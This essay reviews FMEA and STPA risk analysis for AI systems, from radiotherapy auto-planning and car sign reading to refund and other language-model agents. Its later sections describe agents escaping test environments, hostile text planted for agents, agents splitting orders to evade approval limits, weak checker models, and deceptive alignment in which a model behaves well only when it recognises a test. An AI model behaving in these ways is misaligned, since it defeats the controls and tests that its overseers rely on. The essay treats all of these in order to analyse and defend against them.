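Three analyses cover the Radiation Planning Assistant, the software that Nair and colleagues studied with language models. The first, *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (2019), found that the greatest risks included the software aiming the beams wrongly and staff reviewing the plan inadequately. *Using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis to Evaluate Risk* (Nealon, Balter and colleagues, 2022) extended the analysis to the whole workflow. Of its 290 failure modes, 126 arose only because of automation, and the rest could also happen in manual planning. The largest group concerned editing, reviewing and uploading outlines, according to *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*. The greatest weaknesses were inadequate review, reliance on the software's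 own report and omitted quality checks.

Nair and colleagues added 79 failure modes in 2026. Software errors caused 40 of them and operator errors only 19, but the three ranked highest were all operator errors that concerned responsibility for checking.

However, the centre that develops the software was involved in all three analyses, and software developers were on the rating team in 2026. A German hospital that had no role in developing the software found a similar pattern, which gives the results some independent support.

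Wegener, Käthner and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis*, studied radiotherapy that staff adapt to the patient's anatomy at each session. The patient lies on the machine while it takes a new scan, and software proposes new outlines and a new plan. A doctor, a physicist and radiation therapists (the staff who operate the machine) review the proposal before treatment. The hospital had listed 122 failure modes before starting. During the first year, staff gave 400 adapted treatments and reported every irregularity, including errors they caught in time. The team then revised the list to 111, merging similar entries and adding new ones.

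The irregularity staff reported most often in adapted treatments, 24 times, was a poor outline of the treatment target by the software. Yet "software-generated target volumes incorrect" ranked 19th, with an RPN of 43. The highest-ranked failure, with an RPN of 102, was that the usual doctor is away and a stand-in doesn't know the details of the patient's case. This is probably because a team at the machine checks every outline, while nobody routinely checks what the stand-in knows. A hospital that used the same software without such a team could get a very different ranking.

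Wegener and colleagues also rated a workflow they had never tried, in which two therapists would run most sessions alone and call a doctor or physicist when necessary. The risk scores of twenty failure modes changed, but the average barely moved. The score for an uninformed stand-in fell from 102 to 83, while the score for wrong software outlines rose from 43 to 46. These scores are opinions about a hypothetical workflow, but comparing two ways of using the same software is an easy way to find out which steps matter before changing the staffing.

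The hospital's improvements had created two of the six highest-ranked risks. Staff had to record each session by hand in a second system, and a missing or mistaken entry could lead to the wrong number of treatments. Removing manual steps can avoid such errors. *Safety and efficiency of a fully automatic workflow for auto segmentation* reports that a workflow requiring no mouse clicks reduced eight failure modes, two of which had RPNs above 125. But automating more steps makes a hospital more dependent on the reviews that remain. In *A multicentre prospective risk analysis*, eight European centres assessed a hypothetical workflow with a single manual review at the end.

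### Testing whether people catch the errors

A hospital can measure a reviewer's reliability by planting errors. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, took errors from the FMEA of the Radiation Planning Assistant and put them in cases for reviewers who didn't know that any were there. The results were often worse than the detection ratings implied:

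| Planted error | Reviewers | Result | Detection rating in the FMEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong lymph nodes selected for treatment | 4 trainee doctors | 2 missed it | 2 |
| Wrong prescription | 4 trainee doctors | All caught it | 3 |
| Three kinds of error in scans | 5 therapists | Caught 13 of 15 | 3 to 8 |
| Slices missing from an outline | Physicists | All missed it | 5 |

On the American scale, a failure that half of the reviewers miss should get a detection rating of 10. That would raise the RPN for the wrong lymph nodes from 40 to 200. The therapist responsible for both missed scan errors had noticed every error and said so aloud, but was distracted and approved all the scans. Reviewers therefore need to stop the plan as well as notice the error.

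The trainees found the prescription form too condensed, so the developers changed its layout. Five new trainees then caught every error. If each still had an even chance of missing the lymph nodes, all five would catch them only about 3 per cent of the time, so the new form probably helped. For the outlines, the developers decided not to count the physicists' approval as a quality check. Instead, they used a doctor's thorough review before final approval as the control.

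In a second experiment, reported in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) had five physicists check 20 prostate cancer treatment plans that a prototype had generated automatically. Four of the plans had the wrong margin, the border that staff add around the target to allow for movement and error. The software had planned correctly for the margins it received. But when the researchers measured the dose using the correct margins, the prostate target typically received 56.2 gray, below the hospital's minimum of 57.

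Two physicists never mentioned margins and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four but also objected to many of the 16 correct plans:

| Physicist | Wrong margins caught, out of 4 | Correct margins flagged as wrong, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 11 |
| C | 4 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

Of the 43 flags that A, B and C raised, only 12 concerned real errors. Wrong margins should be much rarer in a clinic than in this test, so an even smaller share of flags would be right there, and colleagues might learn to ignore the flags. Some physicists measured the margins by hand, which is difficult in three dimensions, and one redrew them in a different program that produces slightly different shapes. Putting "NonStandardMargin" in the label didn't help, nor did adding a reference outline.

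The physicists did better with prescriptions. Court and colleagues report that the physicists caught 80 per cent of the wrong ones and raised no false alarms, although the paper's text counts three wrong prescriptions and its table shows two. The sample was small, and all five physicists worked at the same institution. But they knew they were in a study, which is unlikely to have made their review look worse than it was.

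The developers are now adding default margins for each hospital, so that staff rarely have to type one. They are also adding an alert when someone changes the default. The study's participants expected both to work better than training or a warning in the user guide, but nobody has yet tested this.

A hospital should repeat such tests, because reviewers' behaviour changes with experience. Mason, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy*, tracked corrections to AI outlines for 1,255 patients and found that staff made fewer after an initial period. Staff may have learned to leave harmless differences alone, or stopped looking closely. A count of corrections can't distinguish the two, but a hospital could investigate by having a second doctor outline a random sample without seeing the software's version.

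### Perception in vehicles

Many cars have a model that reads speed-limit signs and shows the limit on the dashboard. If it reads 80 as 30, the driver can ignore the mistake. Some manufacturers have connected such a model to the cruise control, which automatically adjusts the car's speed. The same misreading can then make the car brake hard in fast traffic. Drivers have complained about this, and about cars that miss a sign and exceed the limit.

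*Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* uses this feature to test a list of failure types. The car industry's handbook has seven, and the paper adds an eighth, "early". It also separates outputs that are categories, such as a speed limit, from outputs that are quantities, such as the distance to the sign. The examples here are illustrative:

| Type of failure | Speed limit | Distance to the sign |
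|---|---|---|
| None | Misses the sign | Sends no distance |
| Partial | Reads 80 as 30 | Reports 60 metres instead of 100 |
| Degraded | Does not apply | Error grows as the lens gets dirty |
| Intermittent | Recognises the sign in some pictures only | Distance drops out and returns |
| Unintended | Reads a limit from a sign on a side road | Gives a distance to a sign that isn't there |
| Exceeding | Does not apply | Reports 150 metres instead of 100 |
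| Delayed | Sends the limit after the car has passed the sign | Sends a distance that is out of date |
| Early | Sends the new limit before it applies | Sends a distance before it has identified the sign |

"Degraded" and "exceeding" don't apply to a category such as the limit, which is either right or wrong. The paper classes a wrong limit, such as 80 read as 30, as "partial", which is an odd name for that error. The limit and the distance need separate rows because the model can get the limit right and the distance wrong.

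This list describes only the feature's output, so engineers can analyse the feature before anyone has chosen a model. The authors judged that the list worked well in this one case, but they didn't compare it with simpler prompts. The six guide words for the antibiotic already include "too early" and "done wrongly", so a team that uses them may benefit most from adding "intermittent" and "degraded".

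Neither list shows which wrong answer matters most. In 2019, Rick Salay and colleagues adapted FMEA to classifiers, which sort what a vehicle perceives into classes. Their method traces how a classification error affects the control of the vehicle. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist may hardly change how a truck drives, while mistaking a pedestrian for empty road could be fatal. Both errors reduce the model's accuracy by the same amount, but they need separate rows in the FMEA.

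Occurrence needs similar care, because a vehicle's camera photographs the same pedestrian many times. If a truck's camera takes ten pictures a second, the truck travels 2.5 metres between pictures at 90 km/h. Suppose two detectors each miss pedestrians in 1 per cent of pictures. The first misses a pedestrian in single pictures but detects them in the next, while the second misses one pedestrian in 100 throughout the truck's approach. Only the second is likely to cause a collision, so the team should count the pedestrians who stay undetected for too long for the truck to brake safely, rather than the pictures with a miss.

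### Unfair outcomes

A good average can hide a system's much higher failure rate for one group of people, just as it can hide a detector's errors at night. In 2022, Jamy Li and Mark Chignell proposed a version of FMEA for assessing fairness, in which the team asks who is affected before it rates severity. The order matters because a team that rates severity first will probably picture a typical user.

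Biased outlines for particular ethnic groups ranked fourth among the failure modes that Nair and colleagues collected. The experts' ratings gave this failure mode a score of 105 (5 × 7 × 3), below the high-risk threshold of 125. Using one set of ratings for all patients can understate such a failure. Suppose the software makes a serious error for 12 per cent of patients in a group that makes up a twentieth of the total, and for 2 per cent of other patients. The overall rate is 2.5 per cent, which gets an occurrence rating below 10 on the American scale. The group's rate would get a 10, because it is above 5 per cent. A separate row for the group would show this.

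Small groups are also harder to test, since finding no serious errors in 40 patients is still consistent with a true rate of serious errors of 7 per cent. The detection rating has a similar problem, because a doctor who corrects one outline can't see that most of the corrections concern the same kind of patient unless someone counts errors by group.

*Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices* (Ranjith, 2026) takes up part of this idea. It advises companies to name the affected populations when they rate severity, and to set a minimum performance level for each subgroup. It is a trade article and isn't based on a trial, so it doesn't show that asking who is affected helps teams find more unfair outcomes.

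### What thirty practitioners thought of the method

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked people who handle the social and ethical risks of machine learning whether FMEA or STPA could help them. Between June and August 2022 they interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies: 11 researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers.

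The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed each for ten minutes. None of the participants was a safety engineer, so their views are first impressions. The paper's description of FMEA also reverses the detection scale.

| | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | Functions or steps | The people affected, what they value and what they could lose |
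| What participants valued | Ordered steps, close to exercises some already did | A view of how people, the model and other systems affect one another |
| What they found difficult | Listing a model's functions; including the people who use it | Deciding where the system ends; reducing social relations to control loops |
| What it would take to adopt | A change in incentives and culture | The same, with more training and more coordination between teams |

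Participants could easily divide a product by its uses, or its development by steps such as annotation and training. Dividing the model itself was harder because a large model has no separate part for each thing it does. Drawing a control structure for a model, as STPA requires, was difficult for much the same reason.

They could easily name failures, such as a chatbot giving worse answers to people with postcodes in poorer areas, but doubted that they could name them all. They also wanted to know whose harm counts when the interests of the company, its users and society differ. FMEA has no column for that, so someone has to decide before the team rates severity.

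Some of their objections concerned the companies more than the methods. Product teams earn credit for launches, and a risk assessment can delay one. A product manager said both methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". A better worksheet won't change this unless someone has the authority to hold back a release.

Later work has partly resolved the difficulty with functions. The ML FMEA supplies a list of pipeline steps, and the car taxonomy lets a team describe failures by the model's outputs without dividing the model into parts. The radiotherapy studies show that an FMEA can include context if the team maps the staff's workflow and tests whether they follow it. None of these studies ran STPA on the same workflow, so they don't show whether STPA would have included context better or with less work.

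Rismani and colleagues object that an FMEA, however detailed, takes the system's function for granted. An FMEA of software that guesses people's gender from photographs might make the software slightly safer, but the worksheet has no row for whether anyone should build it.

Participants also questioned how either method could work for a model with no defined use, or with very many. A developer can't map every workplace that will adopt a general-purpose chatbot, but a hospital that uses one to draft discharge letters can map that workflow, give the doctor's review its own row and plant errors to test that review. Staff may still start asking the chatbot about drug doses, a use nobody has analysed. The guide word "done when not wanted" would prompt the team to list this as a failure mode, and the hospital could then block such questions or analyse that use as well.

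## Adapting FMEA to language-model agents

A hospital that uses a chatbot to draft letters can map the workflow first, because people have decided the order of the steps. An agent chooses its own steps and may choose different ones for two identical requests. For example, an online shop's refund agent might have four tools, for looking up orders, searching the returns policy, sending money and sending email. It might search the policy before looking up the order, afterwards or not at all, so a flowchart of its past work doesn't show what it will do next.

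*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists five features that distinguish agents from earlier machine-learning systems. Agents work over many steps, their tools affect outside systems, people check them only occasionally, they interact with other agents, and they meet situations their designers did not expect.

Unexpected situations make it hard to write an agent's functions precisely. "Deal with refund requests" is as vague as "deliver medicine safely". A better version is "Refund the price paid, once, for an item returned within the period that the policy allows, and pass every other request to staff." The second half matters because Pan and colleagues count it as a success when an agent recognizes that its information is incomplete and asks a person for help. They also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. An agent that correctly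 guesses the return period may guess wrong the next time. But it is hard to check an agent's reasoning, because a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

In a task with many steps, one mistake can lead to another. If each step goes right 99 times in 100 and any mistake spoils the result, a 20-step task succeeds only 82 per cent of the time.

An agent can also do harm when no part has obviously failed. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant whose search tool finds an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The search tool, model and technician all did what they usually do, but none of them was responsible for checking the procedure's date.

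### The four levels and twelve failure modes of AI-FMEA

Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels and call the resulting analysis AI-FMEA. The refund examples here are invented:

| Level | What goes wrong | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Component | The model, its data or a tool gives a bad result | Policy search returns last year's policy |
| 2. Operating loop | The agent skips a check, trusts old information or does not stop | Agent sends the money again after a timeout |
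| 3. Conduct | An action breaks a limit on permission, honesty, privacy or oversight | Agent emails one customer's address to another |
| 4. Network and governance | Agents pass on errors, or people's arrangements for control fail | Nobody on duty at the weekend can switch the agent off |

A serious incident can involve all four levels. Distinguishing them is useful mainly because they call for different remedies. A better model might help with a bad search result, but it won't help if nobody is scheduled to work at the weekend.

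The analysis itself is a table of twelve failure modes, with typical causes, signals that might reveal each one, and controls. This is a shortened version in plainer words:

| Failure mode | Signal | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions drift away from those in testing | More errors on a fixed set of test cases | Monitor for drift and test again |
| Small changes in the input upset the system | Different result when someone rewords the request | Fixed formats and a safe fallback |
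| Overconfidence | Confident answers that are wrong | Pass doubtful cases to a person |
| Invented or unsupported statements | Missing or contradictory sources | Check the source before using the statement |
| Unsound reasoning | Repeated attempts contradict one another | Check the reasoning before the agent acts |
| Unsafe actions | Attempt to delete data or use a password | Minimum permissions, independent approval, a way to undo |
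| Tool or environment fails | Sudden rise in tool errors | Cut-off that stops repeated attempts |
| Bad or outdated memory | Agent reuses old information | Filter what enters memory and let it expire |
| Information lost between agents | Important facts missing after a handover | Fixed handover form with extracts from the source |
| Harmful group behaviour | Agents copy one another or reach deadlock | Keep dissenting answers and appoint an arbiter |
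| Traps in what the agent reads | Text from an unexplained source | Isolate the agent and test it with hostile text |
| Test agent leaves its test environment | Traffic across the boundary | List of permitted destinations, automatic isolation |

The last row is not hypothetical, since agents under evaluation reached real outside systems in 2026.

The table is a good starting list, but it isn't yet a worksheet because it has no functions or effects, and some entries are causes rather than failure modes. A failed tool, for instance, does no harm if the agent stops and tells someone. A team would have to write its own rows, such as "Agent pays twice" with "payment tool times out" as the cause. It could take more specific entries from *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah et al., 2026), which sorts 385 real faults into 34 types, or from the workflow study by Li and colleagues, which has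 65.

The twelve also have no row for an agent that doesn't do something it should. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) found this to be the most frequent error for every agent it tested. The hospital teams that overlooked missed antibiotic doses left the same kind of failure off their lists, and the guide word "not done" would fill both gaps.

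### Should the table have ratings?

AI-FMEA gives no severity, occurrence or detection ratings. This is mostly a strength in a general table, because "unsafe action" could mean a £10 refund to the wrong person or the loss of a hospital's records, and no published rate would apply to both. An occurrence rating would also have contradicted Pan and colleagues' own argument about missing exposure.

Syed and colleagues rate severity, but their table shows that a general rating adds little. They rate five of their twelve examples critical and the other seven high, so a team with limited time still wouldn't know where to start. Syed and colleagues say that the ratings are illustrative and depend on context.

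The table has no ratings, so a company that only copies it gets twelve entries that appear equally important. NASA's critical items list made the worst risks harder for managers to see in the same way. The company has to add ratings from its own tests and logs.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) offers a quick way to get some of them. A language model reads the record of each task, identifies the errors and scores their severity from 0 to 10. This could help sort thousands of records, but a person should score a sample separately, since models' severity ratings in the radiotherapy study were far from the experts'. The model also has only the record to go on, which may not show, for example, that a £10 refund went to a customer who had already complained to a regulator.

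Pan and colleagues measure risk as a form of expected loss, the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They warn that the average can mislead because most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Suppose the refund agent wastes £2,000 a month on small errors, and once in ten years it misreads a product recall and refunds 5,000 customers £40 each. The recall error loses £200,000, or about £1,700 a month on average. Only the recall error could put a small shop out of business, and it needs a different control, such as a limit on total refunds per hour.

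### Using FMEA to sort the warnings from monitors

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, use FMEA after a system has started running, to decide which automatic warnings a person should look at. They consider severity, probability and exposure. By exposure they mean how much of the system a failure affects and for how long, not the amount of use. They leave out the detection rating, presumably because a monitor has already detected the problem.

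The method was tested on an agent system that audits company accounts. The test used generated documents for 120 fictional manufacturers, ten documents each, including invoices and bank statements. For 100 of the companies, a second set contained one planted error, such as a wrong total, which gave 220 runs. The system was deliberately immature, with two known defects. It treated every document as an invoice, and the part that should have compared documents received nothing to compare.

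The monitors produced 10,453 findings. The method sends critical findings to a person and leaves marginal ones to automatic tracking:

| Finding | Number | Severity | Who looks at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted data not grounded in the document | 10,057 | Marginal | Nobody |
| Other marginal findings | 153 | Marginal | Nobody |
| Documents apparently missing from processing | 220 | Critical | A person |
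| Extraction less complete than in other runs | 23 | Critical | A person |

People therefore had to review 243 findings instead of 10,453, a 43-fold reduction. But 220 of the 243 were false, which leaves 23. The simulator had counted hidden files as documents, so the monitor used a count of 20 documents for every run when there were only ten.

The experiment tested less of FMEA than the description suggests. Boston and colleagues used only severity, because they had no realistic data on probability or exposure. Each monitor also came with a suggested severity, and the sorting followed those labels. The reduction therefore shows that most warnings came from monitors labelled marginal, but it doesn't show that the labels were right.

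The label on the 10,057 findings looks wrong. They all came from the monitor that had detected the first defect, which was that the system treated every document as an invoice. The paper defines a failure as critical if it makes the system miss significant findings, and this system missed every planted error. A person who read only the 243 findings would not have seen the warnings about that defect. In an FMEA, the 10,057 warnings would be one row, with one cause and a very high occurrence, and the team would probably have fixed the defect first.

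The most useful result is that the monitors' warnings did not differ noticeably between the runs with planted errors and the clean runs, because the defects affected every document in the same way. A company should therefore plant a few errors before it trusts a monitor that raises no alarm. If the warnings don't change, the monitor can't yet provide evidence for a detection rating.

### Groups of agents

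Companies increasingly have several agents pass work to one another. Reid and colleagues, at Australia's Gradient Institute, identify six failure modes of such groups when one organisation controls all the agents. Their examples are imaginary:

| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Cascading failure | One agent reads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000, and others buy materials, schedule overtime and book lorries |
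| Failed communication | An engineering agent calls a substation "stable", and another tells the public that power is back to normal |
| Monoculture | Five fraud checkers built on one model all miss the same new fraud |
| Conformity | Agents planning a product launch fall in line with the first confident suggestion |
| Poor grasp of what other agents know or will do | One agent orders extra stock while another raises the price so far that nobody buys it |
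| Conflicting goals | One agent splits orders into purchases of $9,999 to avoid another agent's $10,000 approval limit |

An FMEA handles the cascade fairly well. "Misreads the chart" is a failure mode for the forecasting agent and a cause for the purchasing agent, just as the stuck switch appears in different columns of the kettle worksheets. Reid and colleagues suggest putting the false figure into a simulation, adding up the cost of everything that follows, and timing how long a manager takes to trace the problem back to the chart. The total cost would support a severity rating, and the time would support a detection rating.

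The extra stock is harder to catch because ordering more and charging more are both sensible responses to rising demand, so a worksheet for either agent alone would show no failure. The team needs a row for the two agents together, with a function such as "Hold the amount of stock that customers will buy at the price we set."

Information about what is permitted can also get lost as agents delegate. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions in some hierarchies, even when the agents completed more of their tasks. They recommend checking each important action against the original permission rather than a summary passed through several agents.

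Reid and colleagues leave each organisation to assess severity and choose remedies, for much the same reason that AI-FMEA has no ratings. They also focus on agents that make mistakes and say little about agents that deceive.

### The refund agent and its checker

Suppose the shop receives 20,000 refund requests a month and the agent issues a wrong refund for 0.5 per cent of them, or 100. The shop adds a second agent that checks each refund before the money goes out. If the checker catches 80 per cent of the errors, 20 wrong refunds still go out each month, but that rises to 50 if the checker catches only half because it tends to miss the same errors the first agent makes.

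The shop could easily believe the first figure when the second is true. Staff might test the checker with errors they have invented, such as a refund of £400 for a £40 shirt, and find that it catches 80 per cent. But the agent's real errors are the ones that its model finds hard to avoid, and a checker built on the same model may find them equally hard to notice:

| Real error | Errors a month | Checker catches | Get through |
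|---|---|---|---|
| Agent applies the longer Christmas return period to an ordinary order | 60 | 18 | 42 |
| Other errors, such as a wrong amount | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The checker still catches 80 per cent of the other errors, but only 30 per cent of the most common one. At £40 a refund, the row for that error might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Refund an item only if the customer returned it within the period that applies to the order |
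| Failure mode | Agent refunds an item returned too late |
| Cause | Policy page describes the ordinary and Christmas periods together, and the model confuses them |
| Local effect | Customer receives money that the shop does not owe |
| End effect | Shop loses about £1,700 a month |
| Current control | Second copy of the same model checks each refund |
| Occurrence | 60 in 20,000 requests |
| Detection | Checker catches 18 of 60 |
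| Action | Payment tool works out the period from the order date and refuses late refunds unless a member of staff approves |
| Owner and date | Payments manager, by 1 December |
| Proof of effect | Accounts staff count late refunds per 1,000 requests for three months before and after |

The new rule is ordinary software, so it doesn't depend on how a model reads the policy. Suppose it stops 57 of the 60 late refunds and misses three because the order record has the wrong date. If the checker then catches one of those three and 32 of the other 40 errors, ten wrong refunds get through instead of 50. The rule could also fail by refusing customers whose parcels arrived late, so that failure needs its own row.

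A random audit would not have revealed the weak checker. If staff examined 400 requests a month, they would find an average of one uncaught error with the 50 per cent checker and 0.4 with the 80 per cent checker. With either checker, they could easily find none in a given month. A better test would be to collect 100 real errors from complaints and the accounts and run the checker on them again. If it caught 50, its true rate would probably be between 40 and 60 per cent, well below 80 per cent.

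### How independent can a checker be?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer or base architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so using two highly accurate models doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well models judge their teammates and found two reasons that copies of a model fail together. The first is that some cases are hard for every model, which alone would make copies fail together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as independent checkers. The second is weaknesses specific to one model, which raised joint failures by a further factor of 1.66 for Claude Opus 5.5 but did not raise them for two smaller models. Using a different model as the checker can help with model-specific weaknesses, but helps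 less with cases that are hard for every model.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. It had three leading models from different companies judge whether agents had met set requirements, and on average the models' mistakes overlapped by only 16 per cent for research tasks and 21 per cent for coding. The models also differed in strictness, and a strict checker can reject correct work. If it wrongly stopped 1 per cent of the shop's correct refunds, it would delay about 200 honest customers a month to catch 80 errors.

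An independent check can still be of little use. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) compared several ways of judging agents' work. A program that looked for broken rules flagged 178 of the 231 runs that had failed their task, but it flagged so many runs overall that picking the same number at random would have caught about 171. It may have found rule violations that matter for other reasons, but it barely helped find failed tasks. The shop's return-period rule is more useful because it tests for the failure in the worksheet.

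The checker's method also matters. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, asking how an action could be wrong, instead of what would make it right, raised task completion by 5.6 percentage points when the agent wrote down its suspicions before testing them, but by only 0.1 points when it didn't. With the better method, the agent also looked up more new information for each check. Pan and colleagues similarly warn that an extra agent adds little if it only reprocesses the same evidence. The refund checker should therefore open the order record, not just read the first agent's summary.

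Even a perfect check on proposed refunds can't catch a refund that the agent never proposes. That failure needs its own row in the FMEA table and a different control, such as a daily list of unpaid and unanswered refund requests.

### Can a team rate deceptive alignment?

A model might appear to share its developers' aims during training and testing but pursue others when it has the chance, which researchers call **deceptive alignment**. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) list it as a failure mode in an FMEA. They give its cause as training that rewards answers for tricking human reviewers, and its effect as the system taking harmful actions nobody asked for. They rate its severity as catastrophic, its occurrence as "low but non-zero" and its chance of detection as extremely low, and conclude that its extreme criticality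 justifies significant investment.

The usual scores don't clearly support that conclusion. With severity and difficulty of detection both at 10, the result depends almost entirely on occurrence, the rating with the least evidence. The RPN is 100 times the occurrence rating, so an occurrence of 2 gives 200, well below the 336 for the omitted antibiotic dose. In the car industry's table, the same row is Low priority with an occurrence of 1 and High with an occurrence of 2.

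More testing may not supply that evidence. As with the invoice agent, 300 tests without a failure would normally suggest a failure rate below 1 per cent. But suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and recognises nine out of ten. Only 30 of the tests then provide evidence, and the failure rate could be as high as 10 per cent. If the model recognises every test, none of them provides evidence, and the testers can't tell how many it recognises. Touzet and colleagues themselves say that behaviour in a laboratory is unlikely to give certainty about behaviour elsewhere.

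A frequency may also be the wrong measure. Kettle switches fail one at a time, but all copies of a deceptive model would have the same hidden aim, so the main uncertainty is whether the model has one. Experts can estimate that probability, but it would be a degree of belief, not a frequency. They also disagree about how real the problem is. Syed and colleagues call deceptive alignment "largely theoretical" at present levels of ability, while Reid and colleagues had already pointed in 2025 to published evidence of scheming by AI models.

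Detection is slightly easier to study. Researchers could train a model to hide a known aim and see whether a check exposes it. However, a check that exposes a deliberately trained aim might miss one that arose by accident.

A team can make the row more useful by moving "deceptive alignment" from the failure mode column to the cause column. It passes the quick test for a cause, because a model could have a hidden aim and still issue correct refunds for years. The failure mode is then something people could observe, such as "Agent sends money to an account that did not make the purchase." The team can rate severity by the greatest loss the agent's permissions allow, although occurrence stays "unknown". If the payment tool pays only the original card and stops at £5,000 a day, the direct loss can't exceed £5,000 a day, whatever the model's aims.

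This works only if the limits are outside the model. Pan and colleagues suggest describing an agent's duties as carefully as a junior employee's while giving it no more authority than an untrusted computer account. The agent should not be able to waive its approval checks. Such limits don't prevent harm within the agent's permissions, such as favouring some customers over others. They also help much less with an agent that writes software for a whole company, because the damage it could do is hard to limit.

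### When to use STPA or another method

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues for STPA using the example of a calendar agent that can read events, change them and send email. A user adds a private medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleague, mentioning the treatment. The calendar and email tools worked as designed and the agent resolved the clash, but the information that passed from one tool to the other caused harm.

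Doshi and colleagues start with the people affected, including the colleague, and ask what each of them values and could lose. The user could lose privacy, and the colleague could miss a change of time. They turn these losses into rules that a separate program would enforce whenever the agent tries to use a tool:

- **Block:** never send private details to someone who is not attending the event.
- **Require:** after every change, email each person attending.
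- **Allow:** send the first such email without asking the user.
- **Confirm:** ask the user before including anything private.

The "require" rule deals with omissions, which a checker of proposed actions can't detect. Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in a mathematical model by searching every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. They quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. This is evidence about the rules, not about a working agent, and it assumes that somebody has correctly labelled each piece of data as private or not.

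An FMEA could also have found the leak if it had listed a function such as "Tell each person the new time and nothing else from the calendar". But as with the warfarin patient, someone would have needed to have the danger in mind already. People are more likely to think of such a danger if they start from what people could lose.

STPA also covers timing and changes in the system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points to the difference in speed between AI and the people who control it. If a manager needs ten minutes to stop the refund agent, the off switch works but may be too slow. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires that safeguards always match the abilities of the model in use. If the shop switches to a more capable model and keeps its old limits, it may break this requirement even though nothing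 has failed.

STPA still doesn't show which scenario to deal with first. In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) try to supply a number by following a failure along its path through the system. They calculate a control's effectiveness as the chance of catastrophe without it divided by the chance with it. For the refund checker, the equivalent ratio of errors would be 100/20 = 5 if it caught 80 per cent of them, but only 100/50 = 2 if it caught half. Unlike a detection rating, this ratio has a meaning outside the worksheet, as the military criticality number does.

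Karim and colleagues' full risk score is less convincing. It multiplies five other factors, including severity and frequency, and divides by the control's effectiveness. For an imaginary warehouse robot, the score is 2,563,283. They say their scores are not calibrated to real losses and are only for comparison, so a seven-digit score is far more precise than the inputs can support.

FMEA remains a reasonable choice for an agent with a bounded task. Doshi and colleagues also prefer narrow agents, because people can state precisely what a narrow agent must not do. The refund agent has four tools, so six guide words produce 24 questions, which a team could discuss in an afternoon or two. The team could at least look through the 64 possible sequences of three tool calls. With 20 tools, there would be 120 questions and 8,000 sequences. The team could then split the work among narrower agents,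 each with its own permissions, and add rows for the handovers between them. If the work can't be split, STPA is the better place to start, because the team can begin with the losses it most wants to prevent and examine only the sequences that could lead to them.
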